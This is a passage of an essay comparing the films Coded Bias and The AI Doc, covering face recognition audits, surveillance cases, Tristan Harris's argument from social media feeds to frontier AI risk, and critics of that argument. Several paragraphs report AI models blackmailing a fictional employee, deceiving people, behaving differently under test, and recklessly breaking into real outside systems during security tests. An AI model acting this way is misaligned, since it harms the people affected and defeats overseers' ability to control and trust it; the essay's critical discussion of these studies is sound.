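The design has an obvious weakness. Nearly all the lighter faces came from Europe and nearly all the darker ones from Africa, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, so poor photographs may have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa by itself, where the portraits were consistently good and the members ranged widely in skin type. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product making mistakes only on darker-skinned women, 23.8 per cent of whom it mislabelled. The South African comparison group is small, with about 27 lighter-skinned women and 64 lighter-skinned men, so its zero error rates deserve less weight than the 23.8 per cent figure. The result is still good evidence against photo quality as the explanation.

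The cause remained unclear. Buolamwini and Gebru thought darker skin might not be fully responsible, since it could correlate with facial shapes or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the training data. They could not check this because none of the companies described that data.

*Gender Shades* tested gender classification and left face detection, verification and identification to future work. Buolamwini told MIT News that the techniques for guessing someone's gender are also used to find a criminal suspect or unlock a phone, which is a good reason to suspect similar problems in face recognition. But a viewer who concludes from the film that police software picks the wrong Black woman a third of the time is misapplying an error rate for guessing gender.

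Buolamwini and Gebru argue that a group can be scarce in the test data and still be a frequent target of the finished product. They cite an investigation of about 100 American police departments, which found that Black people were more likely than others to be stopped and to be the subject of a face recognition search. Even if the software had the same error rate for everyone, Black people would be subjected to more of its mistakes.

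### The second audit and the quarrel with Amazon

Buolamwini had sent the companies the results in December 2017, before publication. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test on the same faces in August 2018. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft now mislabelled about 1.5 per cent of these women and Face++ about 4 per cent, but IBM still mislabelled 17 per cent.

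They also tested software from two companies that *Gender Shades* had left out. Kairos's software mislabelled 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon's Rekognition, which the company was selling to police, mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Public embarrassment probably does push companies to improve their systems. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they may have been improving at the same speed from a worse start. The companies that improved may also have learned to do well on portraits of politicians in particular. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper explained how to collect the same set. Whatever the reason for the improvement, the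 earlier gap was not inevitable, since Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed it within a year of the study's release.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, called the audit misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which finds general features such as a smile or a moustache, whereas police use facial recognition, a separate feature built on different technology. He said they had also used a version from before a major update in November 2018. He did not know what confidence threshold they had applied, and said Amazon told police to ignore any match below 99 per cent. He reported that Amazon's own test of the new version, on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant differences in gender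 classification. When Amazon searched for parliamentarians among a million other faces at the 99 per cent threshold, he wrote, it got no false matches.

Wood had support on the first point. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, complained that virtually all the news coverage had confused facial analysis with facial recognition, which it called "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's long reply. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. She also wrote that customers often stay on old versions and default settings, and that outsiders could not judge Amazon's test result because the company had not published the make-up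 of its test images. Finally, she noted that the software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the *Gender Shades* test, where Buolamwini and Raji measured 17 per cent. The figures differed because IBM counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99 per cent confidence. A strict threshold reduces errors but leaves some faces without an answer, and *Gender Shades* had found IBM's software least confident about darker-skinned women. It can therefore narrow the gap in error rates while leaving darker-skinned women unclassified more often than other groups, which the error rate does not show.

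Amazon's test of a million faces has the same limitation, because Wood reported how many false matches it produced but not how many true matches it missed. His 99 per cent threshold was also only advice. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office said it used Rekognition only for leads and left decisions to officers.

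Wood was right that the audit did not directly test police searches, and the researchers were right that Amazon was selling a product that misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women as men. Neither side could settle the larger question about recognition. Wood explained that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's own systems, while NIST's test, the main public one for face recognition, used software that companies handed over. This is awkward for Amazon, which accused its critics of testing the wrong thing, and it is some of the best support for Kantayya's complaint that companies sell these systems before anyone has vetted them. Twenty-six researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, sided with Buolamwini and Raji and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Biometric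 Update reported in *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

### Houston, Brooklyn, London and Hangzhou

Apart from Buolamwini's story, Kantayya's most developed example of a decision without appeal is a Houston schoolteacher with several awards whom an algorithm rated as a poor performer. (A synopsis from ITVS, which helped bring the film to public television, places the scored teachers in New York.) The school district used a system called EVAAS, from the software company SAS. Such value-added models predict each pupil's test results from earlier ones and attribute the difference between predicted and actual results to the teacher. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, records that Houston teachers blamed these secret scores for dismissals and lost contracts, and that in May 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process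 claim to proceed. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

This case is well supported, but it isn't about discrimination. The teachers objected that they could not check the arithmetic, and that objection would be valid even if the scores treated every race and sex identically. EVAAS is also a fairly traditional statistical model, quite different from the software in Buolamwini's mirror. Kantayya still has good reason to include the case, because people who cannot see how a score was calculated cannot find out whether it is biased.

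A landlord in Brownsville, Brooklyn, planned to replace tenants' keys with a face recognition entry system from StoneLock. According to Buolamwini's testimony, lawyers for 134 tenants filed an opposition in May 2019 with evidence that more than 90 per cent of the residents were people of colour, most of them women, with many children and elderly people among them. Earlier studies had found higher failure rates for these groups. The landlord had neither obtained the tenants' consent nor asked StoneLock how well the system worked for people like them. StoneLock offered the reassurance that 40 per cent of the Fortune 100 used its products, but its use among office workers at large corporations is a poor guide to how well it would work for these tenants. Marketplace's *Bias in facial recognition isn't hard to discover* (2021) describes the system as installed, but the tenants were trying to block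 it, and the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

The Brooklyn case therefore offers no errors to count, but it does show who is asked to accept such technology first. Virginia Eubanks, who studies how governments automate welfare, argues in the film that the most intrusive technology reaches poor neighbourhoods before rich ones because people there have the least power to object. The Brownsville tenants are an imperfect example of that powerlessness, since they objected and won, but they needed lawyers and a great deal of organising.

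In London, Kantayya films Silkie Carlo and her colleagues from Big Brother Watch beside police vans that scan the faces of passers-by. Plain-clothes officers stop a fourteen-year-old Black boy in school uniform after a false match, search him and take his fingerprints. In her testimony, Buolamwini cites Big Brother Watch's findings that South Wales Police had kept the images of more than 2,400 innocent people after false matches, and that 91 per cent of the force's matches were false.

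That last figure means that 91 per cent of the people the software flagged were the wrong people. This can happen even when the software gets nearly everyone right, because in a search for rare people in a large crowd, false alerts will far outnumber true ones unless the error rate is tiny. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, of whom 50 are on a watchlist, and the software spots 40 of the 50. If it wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 400 false alerts. Officers then have about 440 alerts, of which 91 per cent are false, although the software handled more than 99 per cent of the crowd correctly.

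A police force may find 40 wanted people worth 400 brief checks, but each check can be an experience like that boy's. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police trials and reported in 2019 that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Neither that result nor the Welsh figure shows whether the software did worse on Black faces. The London scenes are therefore only weak evidence of algorithmic bias, though they strongly support the claim that the trials led police to stop innocent people.

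Kantayya presents Hangzhou as a warning, a model of city-wide surveillance, and interviews a young woman there who is happy to pay with her face and to judge strangers by their credit scores. She described Chinese social credit to Stanford's institute as "algorithmic obedience training", with a government score that a person's friends can lower. China had court blacklists for people who ignored judgments, local pilot schemes, and a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, but no single national score like the one she described. The surveillance was real. From December 2019 anyone in China registering a new mobile number had to have their face scanned, and Buolamwini's testimony cites reporting on Chinese software that singled out members of an ethnic minority.

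Kantayya contrasts China with Europe, whose General Data Protection Regulation treats data rights as human rights, and with the United States, which she calls the "wild, wild west". The London trials in her footage complicate this comparison because they took place while Britain was under the European regulation, which doesn't cover police work.

### Broussard's two kinds of AI

*"Coded Bias" Reflection*, by a student at the American University of Paris, describes the film opening with chatbots and robots coming to life before Kantayya turns to cameras and workplace software. Broussard, a data journalist and former programmer, makes the transition by distinguishing general AI from narrow AI. She explains that general AI, the Hollywood machine with a mind of its own, is imaginary. The AI that exists is narrow AI, which she describes as just mathematics that does one particular task.

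Her contrast shifts the audience's attention from the Terminator to a scoring formula in Houston. It also changes who is to blame, since a school district chooses to buy a formula and can be held responsible for that choice. Cathy O'Neil worries in the film about "this blind faith we have in big data", and people may well defer less to a machine once they know it is calculating from old records.

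Broussard's contrast is weaker as a claim about what AI can become. A system made of mathematics can still be powerful, so calling it "just" mathematics does not show that its abilities are limited. The two kinds of AI were also much easier to tell apart in 2020, when face recognition software only recognised faces. A single model can now hold a conversation, write programs and interpret photographs, and it does not fit neatly into either category. Her point about responsibility holds up better, because companies and governments still decide which systems to buy and whom to use them on.

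Reviewers liked the film, with some reservations about how little it explains. Ashley Sosa gave it two and a half stars out of five in Video Librarian and observed that Kantayya keeps technical details to a minimum, which could be a strength or a weakness depending on what the viewer already knows. The film never distinguishes between finding a face, labelling it and identifying it, which is a weakness because viewers cannot tell which of these tasks each example involves.

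Nick Allen of RogerEbert.com enjoyed the film's range of places and ideas, but that breadth also limits how much it can explain. In 90 minutes Kantayya also fits in Hong Kong protesters, the Brexit referendum, and a woman whose risk score threatens the life she has rebuilt after prison. She includes the Facebook voting experiment that Zuboff discusses in *The Social Dilemma*, from which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci concludes that Facebook could swing an election "with a very light touch". With fewer stories, the film might have had time to explain that the experiment measured turnout. To swing a result, Facebook would have had to send its message mainly to one side's supporters, which it did not do in the experiment.

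### Surveillance that works

Buolamwini testified to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 22 May 2019, and the hearing is the film's climax. She told its members that face technology was spreading with almost no oversight and that its failures were already hurting people. One of her examples was Amara Majeed, a Brown University student who received death threats after face recognition wrongly linked her to the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. American police forces, unlike British ones, did not publish how often their systems were wrong.

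Buolamwini argued that making the software more accurate would not be enough to prevent harm. In a June 2018 letter to Amazon, quoted by FedScoop, she wrote that even if its police products were "completely flawless", the potential for abuse against historically marginalised communities would not shrink. She repeated in her testimony that governments, advertisers and personal enemies can misuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy". Devika Girish, who reviewed the film for The New York Times, took its larger critique to be that even perfect technology would dangerously infringe on people's liberties.

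The facial recognition system in Hangzhou is a problem because it works. A person can change a password or leave a phone at home but cannot easily change a face. Someone who goes to a protest, a clinic or a mosque relies on being one stranger among many, and a camera network that recognises everybody correctly removes that anonymity more thoroughly than one that makes mistakes.

This second argument is in tension with the first. One remedy for biased data is to collect more faces from the groups that the software serves badly. IBM did this by assembling a million photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without the owners' consent to that use. This made the people whom the software had overlooked easier to watch. Anyone who accepts the argument from liberty should be uneasy about the improvements that the argument from bias seems to require, at least when the customer is a police force.

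Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, warned in December 2018 that government face recognition could encroach on democratic freedoms, but he later told Business Insider that a ban on all government use "clearly goes too far" and could be cruel. He cited the diagnosis of rare diseases and a search for missing children in New Delhi, though courts and journalists in India doubted how well the search worked. His general point is still fair, because the danger that Carlo and Buolamwini describe comes from scanning crowds and tracking individuals, and a hospital does neither when it compares a patient's features with a list of syndromes.

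The remedies in the film allow for that distinction. O'Neil wants an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that checks medicines before companies may sell them. Kantayya agrees, and told Stanford's institute that having a regulator for food "doesn't mean I don't like food". Buolamwini asked Congress to stop police from adopting the technology "unless and until appropriate regulatory mechanisms are put in place". An agency could test error rates for each group before a product went on sale, but a test of accuracy alone would pass the flawless system that Buolamwini warned about in her letter to Amazon.

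## The case that social media was the first stage of a larger AI danger

In 2019, while Buolamwini was asking Congress to keep face recognition away from the police, Tristan Harris was helping Orlowski make a film about social media feeds. Harris now works mostly on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the risk that people will lose control of it. He says he hasn't changed the subject, because social media was a small, early AI with the wrong goal and companies are now building much stronger ones under the same pressures.

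### From feeds to the AI labs

Harris explained the change on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026. He said that in January 2023, he and Aza Raskin took calls from people inside AI labs. The callers warned that a sudden jump in capability was coming with GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. They said the race between the labs was out of control, and they wanted Harris and Raskin to alert Washington and the public. Harris asked why the people who had worked on AI safety for years weren't already handling this. He admits he "wasn't really tracking" AI, so the callers seem to have wanted his audience more than his expertise.

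Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and turned the results into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco to national security staff, media contacts and others who knew them from *The Social Dilemma*. The Center for Humane Technology then made what Harris calls "a full pivot" into AI.

Harris had already described the idea behind the pivot in Stanford eCorner's *The End Game of AI* (2017), a clip from a talk he gave while running the campaign that became the Center. He pointed to programs that had learned chess and Go, overtaken every human player and never fallen behind again. Companies had since told this kind of AI to "play chess against this human being's mind", he said, and each click made the system stronger because attention brought in money, which bought computing power. He then brought up the paperclip maximiser, a thought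 experiment about an AI that turns the whole world into paper clips because someone told it to make them. Harris said people were working hard to prevent such a thing when it had "basically already happened" in the form of a news feed.

The chess comparison overstates the software's power. Chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, whereas a person can get bored with a feed or delete the app, and platforms do lose users. But the talk matters for judging Harris's motives. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of Harris, reports in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) that the Center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, partly to promote "messaging cohesion" among people worried about that risk. As she says, this means the Center is not a neutral party. Still, Harris was comparing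 feeds to a runaway AI in 2017, so he can hardly have invented the comparison to please a funder.

### The argument from feeds to frontier AI

Harris has never set the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A recommender system is a simple AI, and companies gave it an objective that conflicts with what users and society want.
2. In pursuing that objective, it did wide damage.
3. Competition for attention kept any one company from holding back.
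4. The companies that build far more capable AI face the same kind of competition.

He concludes that frontier AI will do damage on a larger scale unless someone changes the terms of the race.

On Hagens's podcast, Harris called the feed a "little baby AI" that only chose and ordered posts. He said this was still enough to wreck democracies and create the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. Calling a feed a simple AI is fair, but his claim about the damage is much easier to dispute. If feeds contributed only a little to anxiety and political division, they are a much weaker precedent for the danger of frontier AI, though people might still fear it for other reasons.

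Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, explains more exactly how the wrong objective could do harm. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers software that selects posts to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they already like, or by changing people until their clicks become easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable. The software would only have to learn that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks later on, which it could do without any concept of politics.

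Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose a feed shows a woman ten posts a day for 100 days. If it leaves her opinions alone, she clicks on 20 per cent of them, which makes 200 clicks. Now suppose it spends the first 20 days on angrier posts. She clicks on only 15 per cent of those, but they turn her into a partisan who clicks on 35 per cent of everything she sees for the other 80 days:

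10 × 20 × 0.15 + 10 × 80 × 0.35 = 30 + 280 = 310 clicks

Software that maximises clicks over the whole period will change her, but software that maximises only the next click will not, because the ordinary posts get more clicks on each of the first 20 days.

Russell's mechanism therefore needs a system that is rewarded for what users do later. The scoring formulas behind most feeds do not meet that condition, because they estimate the response to one post at a time. But in 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported using reinforcement learning, which can reward later results, in YouTube's recommender system. Engineers can also produce the effect with software that does not plan ahead, by testing several versions of a feed and keeping the one that brings people back for the most weeks. So the mechanism is possible, but Russell did not measure it, and confirming it would require tracking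 how users' views change.

### Did anyone lose control?

A critic could accept all of this and reply that feeds worked as intended, since Facebook wanted revenue and got a great deal of it. Its engineers could change the weights in the formula whenever they liked, just as YouTube's engineers had replaced clicks with watch time. Many products make money for their owners while hurting other people. Governments deal with polluting factories through taxes, liability and rules, without needing a theory of rogue machines. *The Social Dilemma* itself spends much of its time on the business model.

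In 2017 Harris partly explained how software can end up optimizing for something other than what its owner says he wants. He said Mark Zuckerberg thinks he programmed the system to make the world more open and connected, but translated that goal into engaging people, in a business that runs on attention. Facebook's 2018 feed change is an example. It was meant to encourage conversation between friends and family, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company's own researchers had found that it rewarded outrage. The Journal also reported, however, that Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he worried about losing engagement, so the case does not show an owner losing control of his software.

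The objection is mostly right. Harris calls feeds misaligned with users and society. AI safety researchers worry about that too, but many worry more about a system that conflicts with its makers and that they cannot correct. Feeds are evidence that companies will keep running a profitable system that harms other people and that governments will be slow to stop them, but they are not evidence that machines will escape human control.

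Harris has to draw on newer AI models for evidence about control. He told Hagens that models already blackmail and deceive people "when you put them in certain situations", and that some behave differently when they recognise a test. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) has since described worse cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These incidents bear directly on control, but their importance does not depend on social media having come first.

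### The race

The argument about competition carries over best from social media to AI, though not perfectly. In the 2017 talk, Harris said that rivals for attention kept needing something extra to stay ahead, so they added AI. In October 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the AI race will change once people fear everybody losing more than losing to each other.

Competition does not obviously explain what social media companies did. Facebook's critics have often accused it of monopoly, and a monopolist is freer than most companies to show restraint. Competition fits later years better. After TikTok took off, Instagram and YouTube built their own streams of short recommended videos, apparently under pressure to keep up.

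Frontier AI also differs from feeds in what the competitors are selling. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI safety writer who agrees that the technology could kill everyone, makes this point in *Movie Review*, written as thezvi. He thinks the claim that the lab with the least safety wins is weak. It assumes that safety makes a model less useful, which he thinks has not been true so far, and that the labs are roughly level. A feed with fewer enraging posts probably loses clicks, but an assistant that reliably follows instructions is worth more to its customers. Commercial pressure should then fix the failures that customers notice. It will do much less about the failures that worry Mowshowitz, which show up only rarely or only once a model has more power than it has now.

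Harris also argues that AI's harms can prevent its benefits, but not the reverse. An AI that cures cancer does nothing to stop a different AI from going rogue, he says, while a rogue AI could cancel every benefit. This is true of extinction, but he overstates it for lesser harms, because some benefits are defences, such as software that finds and repairs security holes. He describes AI as "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk", which can't guide a decision because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs estimates of how likely and how large the harms are, and the history of social media feeds doesn't provide them.

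### The AI Doc

Harris's argument reached cinemas in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and opened across the United States on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Davis Coombe, who co-wrote and edited *The Social Dilemma*, was one of the new film's two editors, but Orlowski neither directed nor produced it. The producers include Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, who made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Ted Tremper, whose background is in comedy and journalism.

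In the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, three of the filmmakers told Harris and Raskin how the film was made. Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of the Center's podcast during the pandemic and arranged a meeting. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Harris and Raskin got in touch to ask how much the filmmakers knew about large language models. Kwan then recruited Tremper by sending him the "AI Dilemma" talk. Tremper remembers Kwan explaining that social media had been a race to the bottom of the brainstem and that AI would be a race for intimacy.

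Tremper says the team interviewed more than 40 people on camera and spoke to over a hundred more for background, including current or former staff of every leading lab. Roher and Tyrell were both expecting their first children, and Roher's fear for his child unifies the film. Halfway through, according to Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, he tells his parents that he is making "a movie about the end of the world".

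Roher first interviews people who expect catastrophe, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. His pregnant wife then tells him to go and find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts who promise cures and abundance. A third group, including the linguist Emily Bender, raises concerns about deepfakes, inequality, and the power and water that AI consumes. Finally, he turns to the heads of the AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed to speak, Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up. Altman, also an expectant father, says he isn't scared. In *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Silverstein (2026) recalls hearing the Sundance audience respond with something between a laugh and a gasp.

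Tremper thinks these interviews set AI apart from fossil fuels, leaded petrol and asbestos because the heads of AI companies say openly that their products could do catastrophic harm, whereas the makers of the others hid the worst of what they knew. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Harris's claim about competition is most persuasive here, because it is hard to think of a better explanation for why people who believe AI could be this dangerous keep building it, unless they believe it less than they say.

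Two speakers from *Coded Bias*, Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru, also appear in *The AI Doc*. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* criticizes the film for featuring Gebru only briefly and not making more of critics like her. Harris has a much larger part. Weiss-Blatt observes that Roher places Harris midway between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, that the film gradually adopts Harris's view, and that it ends with his call to action. The Center's other co-founders, Raskin and Randima Fernando, also appear.

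### What the two communities made of it

People worried about existential risk mostly liked *The AI Doc*. Mowshowitz called it "a brilliant piece of work", partly because Roher openly wants to be talked out of his fear. Mowshowitz was struck that the AI enthusiasts offered hardly any argument beyond the good record of earlier technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, hoping to get the film into more cinemas. Guillaume Verdon, who advocates faster AI development and posts as Beff Jezos, thought the film was pretty balanced. In *Movie Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Roher had done about as well as anyone could with such an enormous question in 100 minutes.

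In their newsletter piece *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) dismiss Roher's documentary as hype of the "doomer-booster variety". Bender had agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate, and she objects that he let his speakers say almost anything. One of them claims, unchallenged, that AI can make pictures "from scratch", though image generators depend on vast collections of other people's pictures.

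Roher was fairly even-handed between people who expect powerful AI to ruin everything and people who expect it to fix everything, but this balance leaves out Bender, who doesn't expect powerful AI at all. Her scepticism about capability looks much weaker given what models could do by late 2026, but her complaint about unchallenged claims stands regardless. Mowshowitz calls the third group's worries "boogeymen" and says he will allow them because a film has to cover its bases. Neither review conveys that Roher was trying to bring people together.

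Bender preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, which also premiered at Sundance in 2026. Its director, Valerie Veatch, began work on it after she got racist and sexist results from OpenAI's video generator Sora and found the company uninterested. She then traced machine learning back through statistics to eugenics. Sundance had shown a similar pair of films in 2020, *The Social Dilemma* about civilisation in danger and *Coded Bias* about discrimination. Cathy O'Neil appeared in both of those films, and Bender appears in both of the 2026 films.

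Other critics complained that Roher was too gentle. Weiss-Blatt accuses him of giving "false balance" to people without evidence. She cites, for example, a scene about a test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, replies that it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that Anthropic's staff went through hundreds of prompts to arrive at that scenario. Nobody instructed the model to blackmail anyone, but viewers should have heard how much work went into creating the scenario. Harris's remark to Hagens about "certain situations" was more careful than the film.

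TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) describes the film as too late and unable to keep up with its subject. Tremper says the team knew this would happen and chose material that would still hold true in six months or six years. As a result, the film leaves out most of the news that might have tested the speakers' predictions.

### The hope for another The Day After

Since 2023, Harris and Raskin had wanted what they call a *Day After* for AI. *The Day After* was a television drama about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched on one night in 1983. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to cut nuclear arsenals. Harris admits that the film was no "magic bullet". Kwan thought AI would be harder to dramatize, because nuclear war has one obvious worst case to put on screen, while AI could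 go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies".

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers' page on the film, it took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend, about $820 per cinema, and $1,271,825 over its two weeks of release. At about $12 a ticket, that total represents a little over 100,000 people. The campaign to get it into more cinemas failed, as the number never rose above 786.

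The film came to Netflix on 15 September. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now watch it and asked supporters to share it with five others. The film did not make Netflix's list of the ten most-watched English-language films for 14 to 20 September, on which *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views (Netflix, 2026). The list covers only the film's first, incomplete week on Netflix, which did not offer it in every country, and people could already rent it or stream it elsewhere. Even a generous guess at its total audience is far below that of *The Day After*, which nearly half of all Americans watched at once.

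### The roadmap, the lawsuit and the letters

The Center's programme is less apocalyptic than its co-founders' interviews. It has published an AI Roadmap, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for viewers of the film, sets out the seven principles behind it:

- Companies should test products before release, and the burden of proof should lie with them.
- They should owe the public a duty of care, with the liability that makers of drugs and cars already have.
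- They should not design AI to seem human.
- AI should not make human skill and work worthless.
- Companies should not treat people's data and attention as raw material.
- Governments should agree on international limits.
- The people whom AI affects most should share in decisions about it.

None of the seven mentions extinction or machines that escape control. The text on international limits covers surveillance, manipulation and destabilisation. Someone who thought existential risk was nonsense could endorse nearly all of the list. The demand for tests before release is close to O'Neil's proposal in *Coded Bias*. The Center's equally mixed list of allies includes Fairplay, which campaigns on children and marketing, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and the MIT Media Lab, where Buolamwini did her research.

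The Center has also helped with a lawsuit that combined its older concerns about social media with its newer ones about AI. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The Center gave her lawyers expert advice. Garcia alleged that the company had designed a product that drew a child into an intimate relationship with a machine. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

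Even so, companion chatbots are a more convincing link between social media feeds and frontier AI than the paperclip maximiser is. Their makers have the same reason as social media companies to keep people coming back, but the product is now a language model that can hold a conversation and claim to love the user. Kwan's "race for intimacy" is a fair name for this. The objection about owners still applies, since a chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking may be serving its owner's business. Garcia sued over a product that she said was dangerous by design, and she didn't have to show that anyone had lost control of the software.

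Harris and Raskin both signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the labs as being in an "out-of-control race", much as Harris's callers had that January. No leading lab announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. This ban would go well beyond the limits in the Center's seven principles.

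Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed both. Bengio had earlier joined other researchers in backing Buolamwini and Raji against Amazon, so at least one prominent scientist has endorsed the main demands of both camps.

Maria Ressa, who barely speaks in *The Social Dilemma*, announced a third appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit.

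### Those who did not follow

The Center, rather than the cast of *The Social Dilemma* as a whole, was largely responsible for the move to frontier AI. Orlowski, who now uses the name Orlowski-Yang, returned to glaciers in his next film, *Chasing Time* (2024), which again follows the photographer from *Chasing Ice*. Justin Rosenstein founded One Project, which looks for alternatives to the economic system he blamed at the end of *The Social Dilemma*.

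Jonathan Haidt has written about AI mainly as something that will make social media worse. In an Atlantic article of May 2023, he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that AI would fill public debate with more rubbish and make feeds harder for children to leave. His book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) is about phones and childhood. He takes the damage done by feeds as seriously as Harris does, and he worries about AI, but his main concern is still social media, as it was in 2020.

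Jaron Lanier disagrees with Harris more deeply. In *There Is No A.I.*, an essay for the New Yorker in April 2023, he argued that people should treat AI as a tool rather than a creature, and should see a language model as a way of combining many people's writing. He told the Guardian that spring that the danger was AI driving us insane, not destroying us, which is much the same fear he voiced in *The Social Dilemma*. Lanier can imagine the end of civilisation as readily as anyone in *The AI Doc*, but he expects people to cause it, using machines that don't act on their own.

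O'Neil's focus has changed least since she appeared in both films. Through her consultancy, ORCAA, she audits the algorithms that companies and public bodies already use.

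## The case that talk of catastrophe draws attention from people harmed now

The pause letter that Harris and Raskin signed in March 2023 says that extensive research has shown AI could pose profound risks to humanity, and its first footnote cites a paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote. Gebru worked with Buolamwini on *Gender Shades* and appears in *Coded Bias*. On 31 March, three days after the letter came out, she and her co-authors published a reply that accused it of fearmongering.

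*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) argues that large language models string words together by probability without understanding them, and that they pick up prejudice from the web pages they are trained on. Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, had already lost her job over the paper. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reports that an executive ordered her in a last-minute video call in November 2020 to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Google says she resigned, and she says it fired her. Google fired Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, in February 2021. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to Fortune (2022), studies AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to be harmed by it.

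In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought it ignored three harms already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media spreading rapidly, and a few people gaining ever more power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models.

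The reply, like most later versions of the case, combines four claims: that catastrophe is speculative, that talk of it advertises the companies' power, that this talk takes attention and money from people harmed now, and that the ideas behind it come from a suspect tradition. Each could be true without the others, and the strength of the evidence for them varies widely.

### Imaginary minds and the models of 2026

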